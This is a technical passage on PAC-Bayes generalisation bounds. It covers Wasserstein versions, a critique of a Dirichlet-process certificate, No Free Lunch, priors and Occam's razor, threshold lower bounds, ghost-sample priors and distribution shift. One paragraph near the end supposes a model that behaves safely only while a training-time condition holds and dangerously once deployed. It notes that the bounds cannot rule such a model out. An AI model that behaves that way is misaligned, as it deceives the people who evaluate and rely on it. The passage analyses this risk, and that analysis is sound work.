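Amit and colleagues also prove a Wasserstein version. It requires that the squared generalisation gap change slowly from one hypothesis to its neighbours, with a slope of order 1/n. It covers predictors without any noise, because the distance between two point masses is the distance between the two weight vectors. In their linear regression simulation it gave useful bounds for such predictors. In the example with 1,024 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, however, their bound for finite classes is looser than the Occam bound, which allows a gap of 0.070 for any rule. If all rules are at distance 1 from each other, their bound allows a gap of 0.31 when Q and P don't overlap and 0.073 when Q equals P.

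In October 2026, *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* extended such results from the first-order Wasserstein distance to every order p ≥ 1. The set of hypotheses must be compact, and the bound depends on an integral that measures the richness of the class of loss differences, so the size of the class matters again. The theorem also assumes that the loss changes by at most a constant times the p-th power of the distance between two hypotheses. For ordinary distances between weight vectors and p above 1, this forces the loss to be the same everywhere on a convex set of weights. If the straight path between two weight vectors is divided into N equal steps, the total change in loss is at most a constant times N^(1−p), which tends to zero as N grows. The cases with p above 1 are therefore useful only for other kinds of distance or for sets with gaps, such as finite ones.

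### A prior over datasets

Vashishtha (2026) reports a much bolder result in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, also from October. The paper certifies an error rate of at most 8.8 per cent for an MNIST network with 4.2 million weights, with no data set aside to learn the prior.

The prior there is a Dirichlet process, a distribution over data distributions. For any division of the data space into cells, the probabilities of the cells follow a Dirichlet distribution. The strength α of the process acts like a number of imaginary examples spread according to a base distribution, and each real example adds 1 to the count of its cell. Training on a random data distribution gives random weights, so the process before and after seeing the data defines a prior and a posterior over networks.

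By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between those weights is indeed at most the KL divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. But the certificate uses the KL divergence between the probabilities of 256 cells. Grouping data into cells is also a transformation, so this divergence has the same upper bound. The certificate requires the divergence for the cells to be larger than the one for the weights, and a shared upper bound doesn't establish that.

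The third number is infinite here. A draw from a Dirichlet process puts all its probability on separate points. After the data, each training example is one of those points with probability 1. Before the data, the points come from a uniform base distribution, so the probability that any of them is a given training example is 0. The prior and posterior processes are therefore mutually singular. By Vashishtha's formula for the cells, the KL divergence grows with the number of cells. With α = 10 and a single training example, it is 2.7 nats for 256 equal cells, 10.9 for a million and 24.7 for a trillion.

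Random labels test the theorem directly. The experiment divides the images into cells by their features, so the labels don't affect the counts. The penalty is 8.70 percentage points for all six networks in the paper, and it would be the same with random labels. The theorem is stated for any measurable training algorithm, including one that memorises every label it receives. Such an algorithm would make no training errors on 60,000 randomly labelled digits, so its certificate would be 8.7 per cent, but its error rate on new random labels would be 90 per cent.

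## What a small KL term justifies

Suppose a learner has 60,000 training examples and returns a posterior with a training error of 2 per cent and a KL divergence of 600 nats from the prior. With δ = 0.05, the binary-kl form limits its error rate to 4.7 per cent. The argument for trusting it on new data runs as follows:

- The analyst fixed the prior without using the training examples.
- The posterior fits those examples well and stays close to the prior.
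- The training examples are independent draws from one source, and new data will come from the same source.
- Therefore the error rate on new data is probably low.

The theorem makes this inference valid for a Gibbs predictor with a bounded loss. It does not settle how much "probably" covers, why we should have expected the posterior to be so close to the prior, whether we should distrust a learner with a large KL divergence, or whether the data come from one distribution.

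### What "probably" covers

The failure probability δ is the share of samples for which the certificate may be false, but the share of low certificates that are false can be much larger. If the labels in a dataset are coin tosses, every predictor has an error rate of 50 per cent, so any bound below 50 per cent is false. With δ = 0.05, such a bound can appear for at most 5 per cent of samples. Suppose an analyst runs the method on 900 such datasets and 100 learnable ones. Up to 45 of the coin-toss datasets could get a bound below 50 per cent, so even if all 100 learnable datasets get correct low bounds, almost a third of the low bounds could be false.

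This is easy to repair, though the other three questions are harder. Because δ enters the bound through a logarithm, cutting it from 0.05 to one in a million adds 10.8 nats and raises the bound in the example from 4.68 to 4.71 per cent.

### No Free Lunch

The theorem holds for every prior, so it gives no reason to expect a small KL divergence from any particular one. Counting the possible labellings shows how rare a small divergence is. If there are 10,000 different inputs with two possible labels each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. Each function produces exactly one of them, so under any prior over functions, the probabilities of the labellings add up to 1. A posterior without training mistakes can have a KL divergence of 3,000 nats or less only if the correct labelling has a prior probability of at least e⁻³⁰⁰⁰. At most e³⁰⁰⁰ labellings can have that much, which is a fraction e⁻³⁹³¹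 of them all. The bound is therefore useless for nearly every labelling, whatever the prior.

This is one form of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats chance on average over all possible targets. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate them with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Suppose someone observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Then 19¹⁶ functions fit, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits, and it gives f(0) = 9.

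Under a uniform prior over the 361 functions ax + b, the KL term for f(x) = x is 5.9 nats. Under a uniform prior over the 361 functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, the KL term for the cubic is the same. The cubic class was tailored to the data, so it can't serve as a prior for these observations. If someone had fixed it in advance, the theorem would apply to it equally well. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, learning theory supports choosing a small class but doesn't specify which small class contains a good approximation of the truth.

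Past experience doesn't settle the choice either. After a learner has seen the complete functions for any number of earlier problems, the next function could still be any of the 19¹⁹, and equally many continuations lead to each. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to natural selection, using creatures that each compute one fixed function and survive a day only if they answer that day's question correctly. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Doing better requires some preference among functions from the start.

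None of this contradicts the PAC-Bayes theorem. The count includes labellings that nobody expects to meet in practice, and when the bound is small, its guarantee holds however unlikely a small bound was beforehand. If the prior is learned from part of the data, the same question arises about that part. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* points out that a bound can be turned into a lossless compression of the training data if its prior is fixed, but not if its prior is learned.

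### Changing the prior and posterior together

The KL divergence also doesn't depend on what the hypotheses are. Suppose we have a collection of spam filters and any fixed function g that assigns 0 or 1 to each e-mail, and we replace every filter with one that reverses its answer wherever g is 1. Each new filter inherits the prior and posterior probabilities of the old one, so the KL divergence stays the same, even if g is complicated and turns a simple filter into a complicated one. If the labels are also reversed wherever g is 1, the training errors stay the same, and so does the whole certificate. Ebtekar and colleagues note that Catoni's bound on the generalisation gap is unaffected by any such reversible change.

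They make a parallel point about weight norms. Adding the same vector w₀ to every weight vector in a class of linear functions leaves the class's Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the shift adds the same term to every function's correlation with the random signs, and that term averages to zero. The complexity therefore depends on the radius of the class, wherever its centre lies. The usual bound is proportional to the length of the longest weight vector in the class, which wrongly suggests that functions with small weights are inherently easier to learn. Similarly, the Gaussian KL formula contains only the distance from the prior's centre, wherever that centre lies.

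### Is the KL term Occam's razor?

The KL term supports a preference for hypotheses with high prior probability. This agrees with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, only if the analyst's prior favours simple hypotheses. Any prior defines a code in which the most probable hypotheses have the shortest descriptions, so one can always call those hypotheses simple. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" in this sense is "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

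Some philosophers have similar doubts. Ebtekar and colleagues list Daniel Herrmann and Tom Sterkenburg among the critics of a formal version of Occam's razor, and Herrmann's 2020 article on PAC learning and the razor is subtitled "Probably Approximately Incorrect".

Part of Occam's razor still holds, because there are more complicated hypotheses than simple ones. In Seldin's example of decision trees, the KL term was 8.3 nats for a tree of depth 3 and 184 for a tree of depth 8. An analyst who prefers deep trees could swap the total prior weights of the two depths, but the KL term for a tree of depth 8 would still be 180 nats, because that weight is divided among 2²⁵⁶ trees. The analyst could instead put half of all the weight on one particular tree of depth 8, which would reduce its KL term to 0.69 nats. A prior can therefore favour any one complicated hypothesis, but not most of them. The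 theorem justifies caution about large classes, but it doesn't justify preferring one individual hypothesis to another beyond the preference already in the prior.

Wilson accepts that the prior is a free choice but thinks a good general choice exists. He recommends a very flexible hypothesis class with a "soft inductive bias", a mild preference for some solutions that rules none out. In his example, models with a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well on molecules as models with the symmetry built in, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate. Wilson proposes basing a general-purpose prior on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a hypothesis. This length depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes it by at most the length of a compiler between the two, which Wilson puts at kilobytes at most.

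Whether the compiler's length is negligible depends on the size of the dataset. One kilobyte is 5,545 nats. If there are no training mistakes, a one-kilobyte compiler alone brings the binary-kl bound to 8.8 per cent with 60,000 examples, and a ten-kilobyte compiler brings it to 60 per cent. With a billion independent examples, a ten-kilobyte compiler would add less than 0.01 percentage points. Ebtekar and colleagues also note that, for data of any fixed length, someone can construct a universal language that favours whatever they like.

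Wilson also has an empirical argument. Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2024 that both neural networks and real datasets tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, which would explain why one kind of model works on so many problems. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the finding, but ask why it should continue to hold, since arguing from past success is itself the kind of induction that No Free Lunch covers. They propose favouring programs that are short given everything the learner already knows, because, they argue, the learner can't reach the others in practice.

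The disagreement is therefore about what justifies the prior, and it does not affect the certificate. When the KL divergence from a short-program prior is small, we have learned that the data have a regularity this prior happened to favour.

### Thresholds, a simple problem with a large KL term

The conditions in the opening argument are sufficient for low error, but a small KL term isn't necessary. The standard example is a threshold rule on a line, which outputs "no" up to some point and "yes" beyond it. Any threshold between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" in the sample makes no training mistakes. With 95 per cent confidence, its error rate after n training examples is at most (ln 40)/n, or about 0.4 per cent for 1,000 examples, however the inputs are distributed.

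The KL divergence depends on where the inputs lie. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* analyses threshold rules, whose predicted label changes at a single point, using a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1. Let the posterior be uniform over the gap between the two examples on either side of the threshold. If 1,000 inputs are drawn uniformly from the interval, the gap is about 0.002 wide and the KL divergence is about 6 nats. If all the inputs lie in an interval of width 10⁻³⁰⁰, the learner predicts just as well, but the KL divergence is about 697 nats and the bound on its error rate exceeds 50 per cent.

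A prior may depend on the source, so one concentrated on the right tiny interval would fix this case. Such a prior wouldn't help if the inputs lie at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 2⁻ᴷ. At least half of any gap then lies between its upper end and the next possible input below, so the posterior puts at least half its weight on that interval. The interval varies from sample to sample over roughly K/n positions. The prior has to cover them all, so the KL divergence grows with ln(K/n) while the error stays at 0.4 per cent. A learner could switch to a logarithmic scale, but more uneven spacing would cause the same problem there.

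In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Livni and Moran studied learners of thresholds on the whole numbers. They proved that for every such learner, every sample size and every limit N, there is a source whose labels follow a threshold exactly and for which, whatever the prior, with probability at least 1/16 either the KL divergence exceeds N or the error rate exceeds 25 per cent.

The source has to depend on the learner. If the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, it can choose from a list of about 1/ε well-spaced thresholds, and a uniform prior over the list costs only about ln(1/ε). The proof therefore builds a hard source for each learner:

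1. Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, yields a large set of inputs on which the learner's output depends almost entirely on the order of the examples and not on their values.
2. The source draws inputs uniformly from this set and places the true threshold in the middle.
3. An accurate learner must change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" along the line, so its probability of "yes" jumps by at least about 1/n at one of the n examples.
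4. Moving that example without changing the order moves the jump with it. One prior can't be close to the posteriors for all these positions, so the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of their number.

According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), a summary of the referees' opinions, one objection was that the paper used a bound far from the tightest available. This matters little, because the theorem shows that the KL divergence itself is large, and Livni and Moran answered that Seeger's bound can fail too. Another objection was that one-dimensional problems have little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that the result covers every class that contains threshold rules, including linear classifiers in any number of dimensions.

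A more serious limit on the result is that it requires an enormous number of possible inputs. The lower bound depends on the logarithm of that number, taken n times in succession. For 64-bit numbers, a handful of logarithms already gives a negative value, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound for samples of ordinary size. A uniform prior over all 2⁶⁴ thresholds gives a KL term of 44 nats and a bound of 5 per cent with 1,000 examples. That is over ten times the 0.4 per cent from the direct argument, but far from vacuous. Livni and Moran call the mild dependence on the number of inputs perhaps the biggest caveat.

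*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) collects results on which classes have learners with a small KL divergence, meaning one that grows more slowly than n. If the prior may depend on the source, such a learner exists exactly when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time. This dimension is 64 for thresholds on 64-bit numbers, because each forced mistake halves the range of possible thresholds, and infinite for thresholds on the real line. If one prior has to serve for every source, the condition is stricter and is equivalent to learnability under pure differential privacy, a strong guarantee that no single example affects the output much. Linear classifiers with a margin meet this condition, which is consistent with the success of the margin bounds.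 The paper also shows that every class that qualifies has a learner that makes no training mistakes and whose KL divergence grows only like ln n.

### Priors that see a ghost sample

The main reply to Livni and Moran loosens the condition on the prior. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, pair each training example with an imaginary "ghost" example drawn from the same distribution. The prior may depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair the learner trained on. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) credits the idea to Jean-Yves Audibert and Catoni, who called such priors "almost exchangeable".

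This is enough for a proof because, for a fixed hypothesis, swapping the members of a pair only reverses the sign of the difference between their losses. Given the pairs, these signs behave like independent coin tosses, and the proof uses that randomness instead of a prior fixed before the sample.

The gain is large for thresholds. The 2n points allow only 2n + 1 different labellings, so with a uniform prior over one threshold per labelling, the KL term for a single threshold is ln(2n + 1). This is 7.6 nats for 1,000 examples, regardless of how the inputs are spaced. For a class of VC dimension d, a suitable learner that minimises the training error has a KL term of at most about d ln(2n). Grünwald and colleagues recover the classical VC bounds this way, and their bounds also cover learners that return a single hypothesis.

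The reply restores the guarantee for small classes, but d ln(2n) is far too large to give a useful bound for deep networks, which would need a better prior of this kind. The reply also doesn't make a small KL divergence necessary for generalisation. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) cites a result by Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues that some simple algorithms generalise even though this conditional measure is high. A large KL term is therefore weak evidence that a predictor will generalise poorly.

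### New data from another source

Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Suppose 95 per cent of the source photos show a bird in its usual habitat. A rule that uses only the background then has an error rate of 5 per cent, and a certificate of 7 per cent would be correct. On photos where the background is unrelated to the bird, the same rule is wrong half the time.

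The problem can arise even with familiar inputs, because the certificate limits only the average error. With a bound of 4.7 per cent, the predictor can be wrong every time on a group that makes up 4.7 per cent of the source distribution. If that group grows to 20 per cent of the data, the error rate can rise to 20 per cent or more.

The KL term also cannot rule out a predictor that changes its behaviour later. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to AI safety. If some condition holds throughout training but fails once the model is in use, safe training responses fit a model that is safe only under that condition, and dangerous otherwise, as well as they fit one that is always safe. Both models have the same training error, so only the prior can separate them. With a short-program prior, an exception that takes 20 bytes to describe adds 111 nats to the KL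 term, which raises the 4.7 per cent bound by about 0.3 percentage points.

Extensions to shifted data need an assumption about the shift. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) treats the problem for linear classifiers with the Gaussian prior and posterior of the margin bounds. With two classes, an identity separates what one can measure from what one has to assume. Let d again be the probability that two hypotheses drawn from Q disagree on a new input, and let e be the probability that both are wrong. Then

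R(Q) = d/2 + e.

Estimating e requires labels, but estimating d does not, so an analyst with no labels from the new source has to assume a link between the sources. One possible assumption is that no labelled example is more than β times as likely under the new source as under the old one, so e can grow by at most a factor of β. If e was 0.02 in the old source, d is 0.16 in the new one and β is 3, the new error rate is at most 0.16/2 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.14, or 14 per cent. Checking β requires labels from the new source, and β is infinite if the new source contains anything that the old one never produced.

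Wilson notes that researchers have adapted the bounds to language models, whose training tokens depend on one another. A standard method for such data compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. Hoeffding's lemma applies to each difference in turn, starting from the last, so the proof needs no independence and the KL term stays the same. But the bound now limits a different quantity, the average expected loss if each token were redrawn after the same preceding text. An exact copy of an earlier example has an expected loss, given the past, equal to its actual loss, so it adds no information about new data. For a guarantee about new documents, the analyst has to assume that the documents are independent draws from one source, and n is then the number of documents.

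A similar bound holds without assuming any source for the data. If a list of predictors is mixed using fixed weights that sum to at most 1, then on every data sequence the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor with weight w by at most ln(1/w), the same term as in the Occam bound. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to all programs, giving shorter ones more weight and letting each use everything the learner already knows. They prove that another predictor can beat the mixture only by about as much as its code contains extra information about the data. The mixture cannot be computed, and the result holds for log loss. If errors are counted instead, there is a sequence on which such a method gets every bit wrong. The guarantee is also only relative to other predictors. If the data are coin tosses, the mixture does nearly as well as any predictor without inside information, but all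 of them are wrong half the time.
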